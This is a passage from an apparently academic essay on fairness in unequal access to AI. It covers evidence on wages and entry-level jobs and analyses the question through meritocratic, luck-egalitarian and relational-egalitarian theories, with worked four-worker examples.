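In this case the AI belonged to the employer, so applicants didn't need to buy anything. If applicants use their own AI, a test can become less informative. Cui and colleagues cite laboratory research by Cowgill and others (2026) showing that generative AI can make screening less accurate. A take-home test has the same problem as an exam to which students bring their own AI.

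*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* lists things besides accuracy that applicants use to judge whether a selection procedure is fair, including respectful treatment and a chance to show what they can do. It also describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an AI's rejection if a human manager then reviewed it. This fits Sher's idea that hiring on merit respects applicants as agents. But applicants can like a procedure that is bad at finding the best person, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against treating their approval as evidence that it works.

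### Whether better work brings better pay

Even if employers know who does better work with AI, they may not pay more for it. Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, using official records up to December 2024. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. They found no effect even among daily users, or in any of the 11 occupations studied, although most of these workers negotiate their pay every year.

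One reason is that the gains were small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. But they would have detected a 3% rise in pay. So two years after ChatGPT appeared, Danish workers without a chatbot had not fallen measurably behind similar colleagues who used one in pay. Unequal access can't have done much to undermine merit-based pay there, though workers now have much more capable systems.

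People who changed occupation may be an exception. Chatbot users were more likely to do so, especially to move into IT support and office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to affect the average. They may also have been unusually ambitious, in which case some would have got ahead without AI.

### Fewer first jobs

Studies of pay can't show what happens to people who aren't hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the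 exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable losses. Employers hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares. Young people who got these jobs earned about what they would have earned anyway, so the loss fell on those who weren't hired.

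These losses are compatible with small average effects. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is only about 1% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in an average.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused the losses. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had degrees, their main estimate of the gap fell from 18 percentage points to 9. They point out this could mean either that something else was hurting graduates or that AI is best at what graduates learn.

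Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used official statistics. In employers' records up to the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to that of older workers and other industries. The same measure fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession, long before ChatGPT. In those recessions, however, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. In a household survey that ran to September 2026, the relative fall was about 12%, but it shrank to 2% when Meng and Chen weighted the data differently. They conclude that the figures can't show whether AI was responsible.

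Studies comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't have produced conflicting results. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's jobs in Denmark, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors. That research identifies adopters from job adverts that list AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts capture who uses chatbots. The Danish data also end in 2024, while the gap in the American payroll data kept growing until at least mid-2026.

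If AI is part of the cause, it may be changing which merits employers reward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses but complements knowledge gained from experience. A graduate of 2026 may then be as able and hard-working as one of 2019 but lack the experience that employers now reward, because she can get it only from the kind of job they have stopped offering.

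### Who keeps the gains

In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other work tasks. Since their pay didn't rise, any extra output benefited their employers or customers. The net gain may have been small, however, because employers were also spending on training, oversight and new systems.

Economists disagree about whether AI will make incomes more unequal, or less unequal by disrupting well-paid jobs. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, argue that each view describes a different way AI affects the economy. Wage inequality could fall, for instance, without income inequality falling, if owners of capital receive much of the gain.

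Suppose the four workers all use the same AI, which costs nothing, and each unit of output is worth €1. Their output rises from 320 units to 490, but their employer still pays them €100 or €60 each. The remaining €170 goes to the firm's two owners, Ruth and Rick, whose parents gave them the shares.

| | Wage | Income from shares | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | €100 | €85 | €185 |
| Paul | €100 | €0 | €100 |
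| Rick | €60 | €85 | €145 |
| Pam | €60 | €0 | €60 |

In this case everyone has equal access to AI and wages follow talent exactly, but Rick earns €85, which is €45 more than Paul. His lead was €15 when only the richer two had AI and pay matched output. On Mulligan's view, Rick no more deserves his €85 than the heir to a factory deserves its profits. Someone who worries only about who can use AI would overlook this inequality.

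### Top performers and scarce expertise

Bigoni and colleagues describe a theory by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in which AI takes over routine knowledge work while highly creative people concentrate on the questions it can't yet answer. AI could then narrow the gaps between most workers but increase the rewards of a talented few, leaving them far ahead. The theory depends on such questions remaining, and AI keeps answering more of them.

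Scale could have the same effect even if there were no limit on what AI can do. A designer who can serve ten clients leaves plenty of work for others. If AI agents let her serve a thousand, most clients can hire the best designer, and one who is 1% worse may have no work at all. By Aristotle's rule, being 1% better deserves only 1% more pay, though a meritocrat might be pleased that the best person wins. Most of the winner's income would be economic rent, like Katy Perry's in Mulligan's example.

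The opposing view is that AI makes expertise less scarce and therefore less valuable. Autor and Thompson, as summarised by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, argue that the effect on wages depends on which tasks AI takes over. An accountant's pay may rise if AI does the data entry, because the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people can do it, but may fall if AI does the difficult tax analysis, because more people can do what is left. Bigoni and colleagues cite research in which surgical robots improved the performance of less skilled surgeons and reduced the lead of the more skilled.

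So far, the payroll data don't clearly support either side. In occupations where people mostly use AI to assist them rather than to automate tasks, employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster, but experts' base pay hasn't risen or fallen much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects on wages may be cancelling out, or that pay is slow to adjust. Top performers may also receive their largest gains as bonuses and shares, which the data don't cover.

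### Access or AI itself

We can separate the effects of unequal access from those of AI itself by asking what would still go wrong if everyone had the same system.

| Problem | Would the same AI for everyone solve it? | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rick beats Paul in exams and tests because he brings his own AI | Yes | Unequal access |
| Marks are closer together, so luck decides more | No, it would make this worse | AI itself |
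| Good letters no longer reveal ability | No, it would make this worse | AI itself |
| Pay follows output that Rick could produce only with bought AI | Yes | Unequal access |
| Able young people can't get a first job | No | AI itself, if AI is the cause |
| Owners receive gains that they did nothing to earn | No | Unequal ownership |

Even problems caused by AI itself could favour the rich. On Freelancer.com, employers who could no longer trust cover letters relied more on past work. An employer choosing between school-leavers or new graduates has no past work to judge, so she may rely on the name of their university or a recommendation from someone she knows. Rick's family can help him get both, even if Paul has the same AI.

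## What luck egalitarianism says about AI advantages

Neither Rick nor Paul chose his family or how much talent he was born with. Luck egalitarians treat both as luck, so they are stricter than meritocrats who accept advantages from talent but reject those from family money. In *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, Tan (2008) says that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, but nobody should be worse off just because of bad luck.

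The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" in 1999, in an attack on the view. Its main ideas come from Richard Arneson, G. A. Cohen and Ronald Dworkin, though Dworkin rejected the label. According to *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025), critics of Rawls complained that his theory gives money to people who are poor through laziness. Luck egalitarians avoid this by compensating only those who aren't responsible for being badly off.

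### Brute luck, option luck and insurance

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. Knight (2013), in *Luck Egalitarianism*, gives Dworkin's examples: someone whose shares go up has good option luck, and someone hit by an unexpected meteorite has bad brute luck. If everyone started with equal resources, only brute luck calls for compensation. A freelancer who bets a year's savings on an AI product that fails has bad option luck, while one born in a country where no supplier sells the best AI has bad brute luck.

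Dworkin explains equality of resources by imagining castaways who bid for everything on their island, each with the same number of clamshells. The division is equal only if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Pam would prefer Rick's bundle, which includes the AI, so their resources are unequal by this test.

An auction can't redistribute health or talent, so Dworkin adds hypothetical insurance. We ask how much cover people would have bought against a disability, or a lack of talent, if they had all faced the same risk. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, a government could apply this by working out the average policy, collecting the premiums through taxes and paying the benefit to everyone who has the condition. The notes also include an objection: if I never chose to buy the policy, how can it turn my brute luck into option luck? Dworkin's defenders could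 answer that the policy is only a way to estimate fair compensation, and nobody needs to have agreed to it.

Suppose Rick and Pam had to buy insurance before learning which of them would have the AI, and that each unit of output earns €1. If the policy compensated for lost earnings, it would move €27.50 from Rick's €115 to Pam's €60, leaving each with €87.50. If it bought Pam the AI for €10 instead, it would cost them €5 each and leave each with €110. Hypothetical insurance therefore gives a stronger case for providing AI than for compensating people who lack it.

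But this kind of insurance can also favour the person who is already better off. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of Opportunity*, imagine that Bob has a handicap that gives him half as much welfare from money as Andrea. If two mildly risk-averse people didn't know which of the two they would be, they might agree to give Andrea two-thirds of the money, because she would get more welfare from it. Bob would get more than half only if they were more risk-averse.

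The same could happen with AI. Suppose Ruth and Pam must share 90 hours of AI time and, unlike in our usual example, Ruth gets twice as much out of each hour. Insurance like Andrea and Bob's would give Ruth 60 hours and Pam 30, so Ruth would get four times as much from the AI. When Dworkin heard the original objection at a conference in 1985, he replied that he wouldn't use the insurance device where it had such results. Roemer and Trannoy doubt this is workable, because nobody can specify those cases in advance.

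### Opportunity for welfare and access to advantage

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, compares the welfare people could have had rather than the welfare they end up with. By "welfare" he means satisfying the self-interested preferences a person would have after careful, well-informed thought. He imagines a tree of all the choices each person could make from the start of adult life, with the welfare they could expect on each path. People have equal opportunity only if their best paths offer the same expected welfare, their second-best paths do too, and so on.

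If output is a proxy for welfare, Ruth can choose between 130 units with the AI and 100 without it, while Paul can have only 100. If Paul could get the AI as easily as Ruth, their decision trees would match. He might still turn it down and produce 30 units fewer than she does, but Arneson would not consider that unjust.

Arneson adds that people must know about their options, be able to choose sensibly and have the willpower to carry out their choice. If some are worse at this through no fault of their own, they should get better options to make up for it. In a 1995 postscript he mentions guardrails at cliff edges, which do nothing for careful visitors but protect inattentive ones. An employer who sets up the AI for everyone and flags the answers that need checking does much the same for staff who would struggle to do this themselves.

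In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) largely agrees with Arneson but thinks welfare is too narrow a measure. As Knight explains, Cohen's example is Tiny Tim, who needs a wheelchair but is so cheerful that he would be happy without one. Egalitarians would still want him to have it. Cohen therefore favours equal access to advantage, which includes both welfare and resources. On Arneson's view, Pam would have no claim if she were, and always would be, as content without the AI as Ruth is with it. Cohen could still say that she lacks a resource Ruth has.

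### Three ways to go without AI

Pam makes 60 units without the AI and would make 115 with it. Whether she has a claim to help depends on why she doesn't use it.

| Why Pam has no AI | Dworkin | Arneson | Cohen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She can't afford it | Claim, unless she spent an equal share on other things | Claim, because her best option is worse than other people's | Claim, even if she is happy without it |
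| She can afford it but refuses | No claim | No claim | No claim if she can't be bothered, but perhaps one if she objects on principle |
| She never learned that it would help | Claim, unless she should have known | Claim, unless she was negligent | Claim, unless her ignorance reflects a real choice |

They disagree most about principled refusal. Arneson describes two people in similar positions, one of whom looks after her own interests while the other devotes herself to saving whales. He thinks it isn't unjust that the second ends up with less, even though she did nothing wrong. If Pam refuses to use AI because of how developers got their training data, Arneson would presumably judge her case the same way.

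Cohen's 1989 article describes a man who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he can't be bothered to walk to a street market. Cohen thinks making other people pay for this waste would exploit them. If Pam were too lazy to learn to use the AI, her claim to compensation would be no better than his. But Knight reports that Cohen later defended compensating people for the costs of following their considered values, because it is unreasonable to expect them to act against their own judgement. On that view, Pam's principles could give her a claim that laziness wouldn't. If Ruth thinks those principles are mistaken, though, she might fairly object to paying for them.

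It can also be unclear whether a refusal made any difference. Suppose Pam turns down the AI without knowing that her employer was about to forbid it. Brouwer and Kloeg distinguish accounts of option luck based on choice from those based on control. Pam bears the disadvantage on a choice-based account, because she chose to go without the AI, but not on a control-based account, because she would have had no AI whatever she chose.

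If Pam never learned that AI would help her, whether she is responsible depends on whether she should have. She was negligent if she ignored five invitations to a training course, but unlucky if nobody ever mentioned it. Her age matters too. Course material from Stanford University suggests that children who would rather play than work hard at school aren't responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age.

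People's attitudes can also come from circumstances they didn't choose. In an essay for Boston Review, the economist John Roemer describes a child from a poor home without books who grows up placing little value on education and sees this as part of who he is. Roemer thinks Dworkin would have to hold the child responsible for his resulting low income, but Roemer himself would compensate him. A worker who decided at a badly equipped school that computers weren't for people like her might have a similar claim to compensation.

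### Why luck egalitarians can welcome AI

If talent is luck, an AI that makes talent matter less can make society fairer. We can measure this effect with the variance of output, which is the average squared distance from the mean. When nobody has AI, the four workers make 80 units on average, and each makes either 20 more or 20 fewer than that. The variance is therefore 20² = 400, all of it due to talent.

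When only Ruth and Rick have the AI, the variance has three parts. Talent and access each contribute the square of half the average lead that factor gives. The third part comes from their interaction, since the AI adds 55 units for a less talented worker but only 30 for a talented one. It equals the square of a quarter of that 25-unit difference.

- Access: (42.5 / 2)² ≈ 452
- Talent: (27.5 / 2)² ≈ 189
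- Interaction: (25 / 4)² ≈ 39

| Who has the AI | Variance of output | Due to access | Due to talent | Due to their interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 400 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone | 56.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the richer two | about 680 | 66% | 28% | 6% |

Undeserved inequality falls by 86% when everyone has AI. When only the richer two have it, undeserved inequality rises by 70% and family money becomes its main source. Squaring exaggerates these changes, but the standard deviation, which is in ordinary units, ranks the three cases in the same order. It is 20 without AI, 7.5 when everyone has AI and 26 when only the richer two have it.

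A luck egalitarian objects to the variance in all three rows, but much prefers the world where everyone has the AI. She might want to use taxes to close the 15-unit gap that remains there between the talented and the less talented. If she instead tried to close it by giving the AI only to Rick and Pam, they would make 115 units each, while Ruth and Paul would make 100 each. The variance would again be 56.25, and total output would be 60 units lower than under universal access.

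This welcome depends on AI helping the less talented more. If all four workers had AI but it affected them as it did the Kenyan businesses, with the stronger gaining 15% and the weaker losing 10%, the variance would more than double, to about 930. Equal access would then increase undeserved inequality. Output isn't the same as income or welfare, so these figures matter to a luck egalitarian only so far as people's lives go better when they produce more.

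### Comparing people at the same rank

In the four-worker example everyone makes the same effort, but real people differ in both effort and circumstances. In Roemer's method for separating the two, society first lists the circumstances it thinks people can't control. It then groups people with the same circumstances and judges each person's effort by their rank within their group.

Roemer illustrates this with smoking. Suppose the typical 60-year-old white female professor has smoked for 8 years and the typical 60-year-old black male steelworker for 30. Roemer would say these two people have acted equally responsibly, because each is in the middle of their group. Neither is responsible for one group tending to smoke more than the other.

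In a hypothetical case, workers from richer families have AI and workers from poorer families don't. A worker at the 75th percentile of her group outproduces 75% of the workers in that group.

| Rank within the group | Richer group, with AI | Poorer group, without AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25th percentile | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 50th percentile | 115 | 80 | 35 |
| 75th percentile | 140 | 100 | 40 |

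On Roemer's view, the gaps in the last column are unjust because they are between people who made equal effort, but the differences within each group are not unjust. A worker at the 75th percentile of the poorer group makes 100 units, which is less than the median worker in the richer group makes, even though Roemer would say she made more effort. Making 100 units would put her at only about the 35th percentile of the richer group.

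Roemer's rule for choosing between policies is to look at each rank, take the outcome of whichever group does worst there, and average these outcomes over all ranks. The best policy is the one with the highest average. In symbols, it is the policy φ that maximises

∫₀¹ minₜ vᵗ(π, φ) dπ

where π is a rank between 0 and 1, t is a group, and vᵗ(π, φ) is the outcome under policy φ for people at rank π in group t. The table compares four policies, using three ranks to stand for all of them. The figures for the last two policies are invented and allow for the taxes that would pay for them.

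| Policy | Richer group | Poorer group | Average of the worst outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave access as it is | 90, 115, 140 | 60, 80, 100 | 80 |
| Ban AI for everyone | 60, 80, 100 | 60, 80, 100 | 80 |
| Give the poorer group a basic AI | 88, 113, 138 | 80, 98, 116 | 98 |
| Give everyone the best AI | 85, 110, 135 | 85, 110, 135 | 110 |

A ban would make the groups exactly equal, but it scores no better than leaving things alone because it does not help the poorer group. Since that group is never ahead at any rank, the rule here amounts to maximizing its average.

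The method doesn't determine how much more someone at the 75th percentile should get than someone at the 50th. Roemer and Trannoy say they have no theory of the proper reward for effort. They also reject Aristotle's proportional rule, because its results depend on the units in which we measure effort and outcomes. So luck egalitarianism can imply that Rick shouldn't be ahead of Paul, but it can't by itself determine how much an employer should pay for hard work.

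### When a refusal turns out badly

Critics of luck egalitarianism, including Anderson and Marc Fleurbaey, object that it is too harsh on people who choose badly. In Anderson's example, an uninsured driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn. When the ambulance crew learn he has no insurance, they leave him to die by the road. Anderson says this would be just on one luck egalitarian's version of the view. An equivalent case with AI would be if Pam refused to use it at 30, found at 45 that nobody would hire her without it, and couldn't pay her rent.

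A few luck egalitarians accept that leaving such people without help isn't unfair. More of them add a minimum below which nobody may fall, whatever they chose. Kristin Voigt thinks this compromises the core of the view, because a different principle then overrides it whenever the two conflict. Tan replies that principles of distributive justice apply only above the minimum, so there is no conflict. Shlomi Segall replies that luck egalitarians object only to inequalities, so they have no reason to complain if we restore the driver to the same position as everyone else.

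A minimum income would keep Pam housed, but it wouldn't settle how much she should lose above that level. Brouwer and Kloeg call a rule for deciding this a "principle of stakes". Suppose the AI would have added 5 units to Pam's output when she first refused it, but later versions would add 55. Under the strictest principle, she bears the full loss, however large. Under a more lenient one, she bears only the loss she could have foreseen. The lenient principle seems fairer if her first refusal permanently closed off her career, but if she can change her mind every year, she is choosing the larger loss each time she refuses again.

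Many choices about AI are also gambles that people would rather not take. Someone choosing a career in 2026 has to bet on which skills will stay valuable as AI improves, and no career is completely safe. Knight describes a distinction between people who like to gamble and people who would prefer a guaranteed income equal to the gamble's average result. Some luck egalitarians would compensate people who would have preferred the guaranteed income when they lose. This would cover most people who train for a job that AI then takes over, since few of them chose it because they like to gamble.

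Anderson also worries about people, usually women, who earn little because they look after children or sick relatives. Luck egalitarians might seem to treat this as a choice, and they could say the same of a carer who never finds time to learn to use AI. Several philosophers reply that a sexist division of labour is bad brute luck. A carer's options would then be worse than other people's from the start, which, on Arneson's view, gives her a claim.

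### Telling choice from circumstance

To apply luck egalitarianism, we have to know what people chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* raises the possibility that effort is inseparable from talent. AI could create a similar link between effort and access. Ruth may keep working all evening because her AI system gives her good results within minutes, while Paul may give up because his free chatbot keeps failing.

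Roemer's ranks deal with part of this problem. If better AI makes everyone in the richer group work longer, the extra hours are a feature of the group, and Ruth gets no credit for them. The method can also help us judge refusals to use AI. In the Danish workplaces where the employer did nothing, a worker who didn't use chatbots was typical of her group. Where employers encouraged use and gave training, a non-user was far more unusual, so her refusal was better evidence of a choice.

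But ranks measure effort only if the list of circumstances is complete. Anything missing from the list counts as effort, so Roemer and Trannoy treat their measurements as a lower bound on unequal opportunity. If we group the four workers by family alone, Ruth ranks above Rick, and we would credit her with more effort when she only has more talent. But if we keep adding circumstances, each person will eventually be alone in their group, with nobody to rank them against.

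Roemer lets each society choose its own list of circumstances and expects the United States to choose a shorter one than Sweden. The list can also grow as people learn more. If doctors could measure inborn susceptibility to nicotine, Roemer would add it to the list for smoking. Letting each society choose makes the method usable without a theory of free will, but a society could then leave out family wealth or access to AI and find nothing wrong with the result.

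Arneson and Cohen instead leave the matter to philosophers who study free will. Arneson accepts that if nobody is responsible for anything, equal opportunity for welfare would require the same as equal welfare. The lazy Pam would then have the same claim as the Pam who can't afford AI. The claim of someone who can't afford AI doesn't depend on whether people are responsible for their choices, because she never had the option of using it.

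It would be intrusive for officials to ask each worker why she doesn't use AI, but they may not have to. Roemer and Trannoy imagine a health ministry that wants rich and poor to have equal chances of a long life. In their example only the poor catch tuberculosis, so the ministry spends $13,027 on each case of it and $686 on each case of cancer. If it wanted to maximise average life expectancy instead, it would spend nearly three times as much on cancer. The ministry needs survey data to set these amounts, but a hospital only has to diagnose the patient, not ask about her background or habits. Similarly, a government could offer everyone the same AI without finding out why anyone lacks it, although this would also help people who had wasted their money.

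### The luck of birthplace

People have even less choice about where they are born than about how hard they work. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, uses this to argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Where national income per person is below $1,000, it is almost impossible to earn the average income of a rich country, however hard someone works.

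Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that lucky people have some responsibility to make things fairer, and that access to technologies as important as electricity or AI strongly influences which countries prosper. They conclude that those who can spread the benefits of such technologies have a responsibility to do so.

Nozick's followers can agree that the world is unfair but deny that anyone owes help to people they haven't wronged. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness matters in ordinary moral life. They add that fairness needn't be the only reason help is owed, since rich and poor countries also belong to one global economy whose rules affect everyone. A committed libertarian is unlikely to accept either point.

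The case for a claim to technology rather than money is less obvious. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes which opportunities people have later, and that rich countries aren't transferring enough money anyway, so more of the responsibility falls on those who control the technology. Supplying AI can also cost far less than replacing the income people lose without it, as the insurance example shows. But this applies only where people can use AI. Two billion people have no internet access, and many of them would probably benefit more from a cash payment than from a free AI subscription.

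But the claim is to a material benefit, and people can benefit from AI without using it themselves. A company could keep a dangerous model off the market and still share the model's output, such as new medicines. But a worker in Nairobi who is bidding against Ruth for a contract needs an AI as good as Ruth's to have an equal chance of winning it, even if she has access to those medicines.

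## Can people with unequal AI stand as equals

If a worker in Nairobi loses a contract because Ruth has a better AI, luck egalitarians object that the worker didn't choose where she was born. Relational egalitarians would first ask how the people involved now stand towards each other, including whether clients can dictate terms to the worker because she has nowhere else to go, and whether other people think less of her. If neither is true, they may see little injustice in her earning less than Ruth, even if Ruth did nothing to deserve her lead.

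Anderson gives the best-known defence of this view in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, her 1999 attack on luck egalitarianism. She observes that movements for equality have mostly fought systems that ranked people by worth, such as caste, racism and sexism, and that unequal shares of money followed from the ranking. Her own view, "democratic equality", therefore aims to end oppression and to create a community whose members settle things by open discussion, in which nobody has to grovel to get a hearing.

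Scheffler (2014), in *The Practice of Equality*, also argues that equality is an ideal for relationships and not just another pattern of distribution. In his model, when two equals make a decision together, each gives the other's strong interests as much weight as their own. Under this model, an employer might still give the best AI to Ruth rather than Pam, but he couldn't treat Pam's interest in keeping her job as less important than his own comparable interests. Scheffler (2005), in *Choice, circumstance, and the value of equality*, had already argued that egalitarians who build their theories around choice and responsibility misrepresent why we care about equality, and that they borrowed both this emphasis and an unattractive moralism from conservatives.

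### Three questions about an AI gap

Relational egalitarians still care who has money and AI, because a large enough gap can change how people treat each other. Anderson's aims suggest three questions about any gap in access to AI:

1. Does it leave anyone unable to function as an equal citizen?
2. Does it let some people command others, or put others at their mercy?
3. Does it mark some people as inferior?

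If the answer to all three is no, the gap is not unjust on relational grounds, whoever paid for the AI.

To answer the first question, Anderson considers what people need as human beings, as workers and as citizens. Her list includes food, medical care, education, the means of production, fair value for one's work, the vote and the use of public services. People need equal amounts of only some of these things. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but literacy in English is enough to stand as an equal in the United States, even without knowing a foreign language or any literary theory.

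If employers, courts and benefit offices came to assume that everyone had an AI system, lacking one would be like being unable to read. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so most people can probably still manage without one. But in an occupation where employers hire only people who use AI, AI already belongs among the means of production that Anderson lists.

Anderson's guarantees last a lifetime, even for people who choose badly. Luck egalitarians found it hard to decide what to do for the Pam who refused AI at 30 and couldn't find work at 45. Anderson would limit what society guarantees instead of investigating whose fault the loss was. A smoker with lung cancer would get treatment, but no compensation for enjoying life less. Similarly, Pam would get training, an AI system if her work requires one, and a decent income if she takes a job she can do. She wouldn't be compensated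 for the income she missed in the meantime.

### When one side has the better agent

In Frazier's example, Maria, who owns a taqueria, faces a landlord and a competitor with better AI than hers. People with weaker AI agents probably get worse deals, but a simple bargaining model shows that someone can get a bad deal without being at anyone's mercy.

Suppose a job is worth €1,000 to a client, and Paul won't do it for less than €600. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over €400. If their agents are equally good, they split this evenly and Paul gets €800. If the client's agent is better, Paul might get only 30% of the €400, for a price of €720. His position also depends on his alternatives. If someone else has offered him €780, he won't accept less, and only €220 is left to bargain over. If his rent is due, he might accept as little as €300.

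| Paul's position | Price with equal agents | Price when the client's agent is better | Cost of the weaker agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His rent is due and he has no other offer | €650 | €510 | €140 |
| He can wait but has no other offer | €800 | €720 | €80 |
| He has another offer of €780 | €890 | €846 | €44 |

Paul does better with a weak agent and another offer (€846) than with an equal agent and no other offer (€800). The other offer also protects him from being ordered about, because he can leave. When his rent is due, a better agent would earn him another €140, but he would still depend on this one client. So in bargaining, the answer to the second question depends mostly on whether people can afford to refuse, and less on how good their AI is.

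A libertarian would say Paul has no complaint about €510 because he agreed to it. Anderson disagrees because she thinks private domination takes away people's freedom even when they consented to it in a contract, and that someone abjectly dependent on others lives at the mercy of their wills.

A lawsuit is different because Maria can't walk away from it. Suppose her landlord's AI drafts 200 pages of legal argument overnight, far more than her free chatbot can handle. She has a legal right to reply but no practical way to use it. She isn't taking part as an equal, even if her case is so weak that she would have lost anyway.

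AI could also improve Maria's position. Before he had AI, her landlord probably had a lawyer, while she may have had nobody. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that AI agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Agents could challenge unfair charges, compare the standard terms that few people read, and help customers with the same grievance complain together. If Maria's AI becomes good enough to explain her lease and draft a competent reply, she and her landlord may be closer to equals than before, even if his AI is far better.

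An AI agent can help someone deal with a company only if the company lets it in. *The Agentic Web* describes how online platforms treat AI agents as malicious bots and block them, often secretly. Amazon and WhatsApp have restricted automated access in their terms of service. A legal standard emerging in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity would require an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. Companies would then decide whether their customers may bring a representative, which would give them considerable power over those customers even if every customer had an excellent agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that people who may use a service themselves should normally be able to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available.

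### Depending on a company for help with thinking

Everyone who uses a commercial AI system depends on the company that supplies it. Carter (2025) argues in *Relational equality for extended minds* that this sort of dependence can threaten people's equal standing. Her examples are ordinary software and online storage, but her argument seems to apply at least as well to AI.

Carter starts with two claims from the literature on the extended mind. The weaker is that we rely on things outside our heads to help us think, which is hard to deny. She herself relies on a word processor, a system for her notes and a calendar that reminds her of appointments. She concludes from this claim that we have an interest in surroundings that support our thinking.

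This interest covers only support for thinking that helps us pursue what we value, not every increase in mental power. Better support for brooding, for example, could make a depressed person's life worse. When the social network Bebo closed, Carter could no longer look up what she had posted there as a teenager, but she hardly minded. Breaking her smartwatch, which reminded her of things she cared about, did make her life worse.

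The stronger and more controversial claim is that some of these things are literally parts of our minds. If so, Carter argues, we also have an interest in "extended mental authenticity". She borrows John Christman's test, under which a belief or desire is authentic if the person wouldn't deeply repudiate it on reflection. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate. The new preference is harmless, but something has still gone wrong if the person would feel alienated from it on reflection. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, someone who secretly rewrites it interferes with his mind as the hypnotist does.

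Carter calls these core interests because they come from what it is to be a person. In Scheffler's model, they would therefore count as strong interests whenever a decision affected them, and a powerful party would have to give them as much weight as its own.

She applies this to software. People used to buy a program once and keep it. Now they typically pay a continuing fee for programs such as Photoshop and store their files on a company's servers. They can lose access if they can't pay, or if the company goes bankrupt or decides to end the service. In April 2025, LG announced that it would end software upgrades for its phones, so owners who missed the deadline risked going without security updates. LG may have had good business reasons, since few people still used its phones, but Carter points out that this doesn't help the users who relied on them.

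On a standard relational view, rules requiring companies to compensate their users might be enough to prevent domination. Carter doubts that compensation is enough when core interests are at stake. She suggests that justice may require public ownership of the servers, or may even be incompatible with this way of selling software.

Besides taking a tool away, an AI company can change how a model reasons or what it recommends, and a worker who accepts its answers automatically may not notice. If the AI is part of her mind, the company has altered her thinking without asking her. Even if it is only a tool, she still has Carter's first interest, so the case for protecting her doesn't depend on the controversial claim that the AI is part of her mind. But money seems such a poor remedy because of the second interest. Without that interest, a user who gets reasonable notice, her own data and enough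 money to switch to a rival may have little left to complain about.

For the same reason, I don't think Carter's most radical suggestions carry over to AI as a whole. They fit a system that someone has relied on for years and can't replace. Her discussion of dementia care offers a more moderate standard. Moving people with dementia out of homes that support their memory can do them serious harm. Carter doesn't rule out such moves, but she wants the people making the decision to justify it to a high standard and to face strict checks on their power. An AI company could likewise withdraw a dangerous model, as long as it had to justify the decision to someone outside the company.

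Equal access doesn't remove this problem and may increase it. If Ruth, Paul, Rick and Pam all depend on the same AI from one company, none of them has an advantage over the others, but the company has power over all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) says that for relational egalitarians, spreading domination evenly doesn't make it acceptable.

### Pride and humiliation

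People who have enough to live on and take orders from nobody can still feel that others look down on them. Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that meritocracy encourages this, even if the competition is perfectly fair. Winners come to believe their success is entirely their own doing, and losers feel humiliated because they seem to have only themselves to blame. Sandel compares an aristocracy and a meritocracy with the same gap between rich and poor. In the aristocracy, a poor person has little hope of rising but knows that her poverty is no reflection on her. In the meritocracy, she has a better chance, but if she stays poor, she may conclude that she deserves it.

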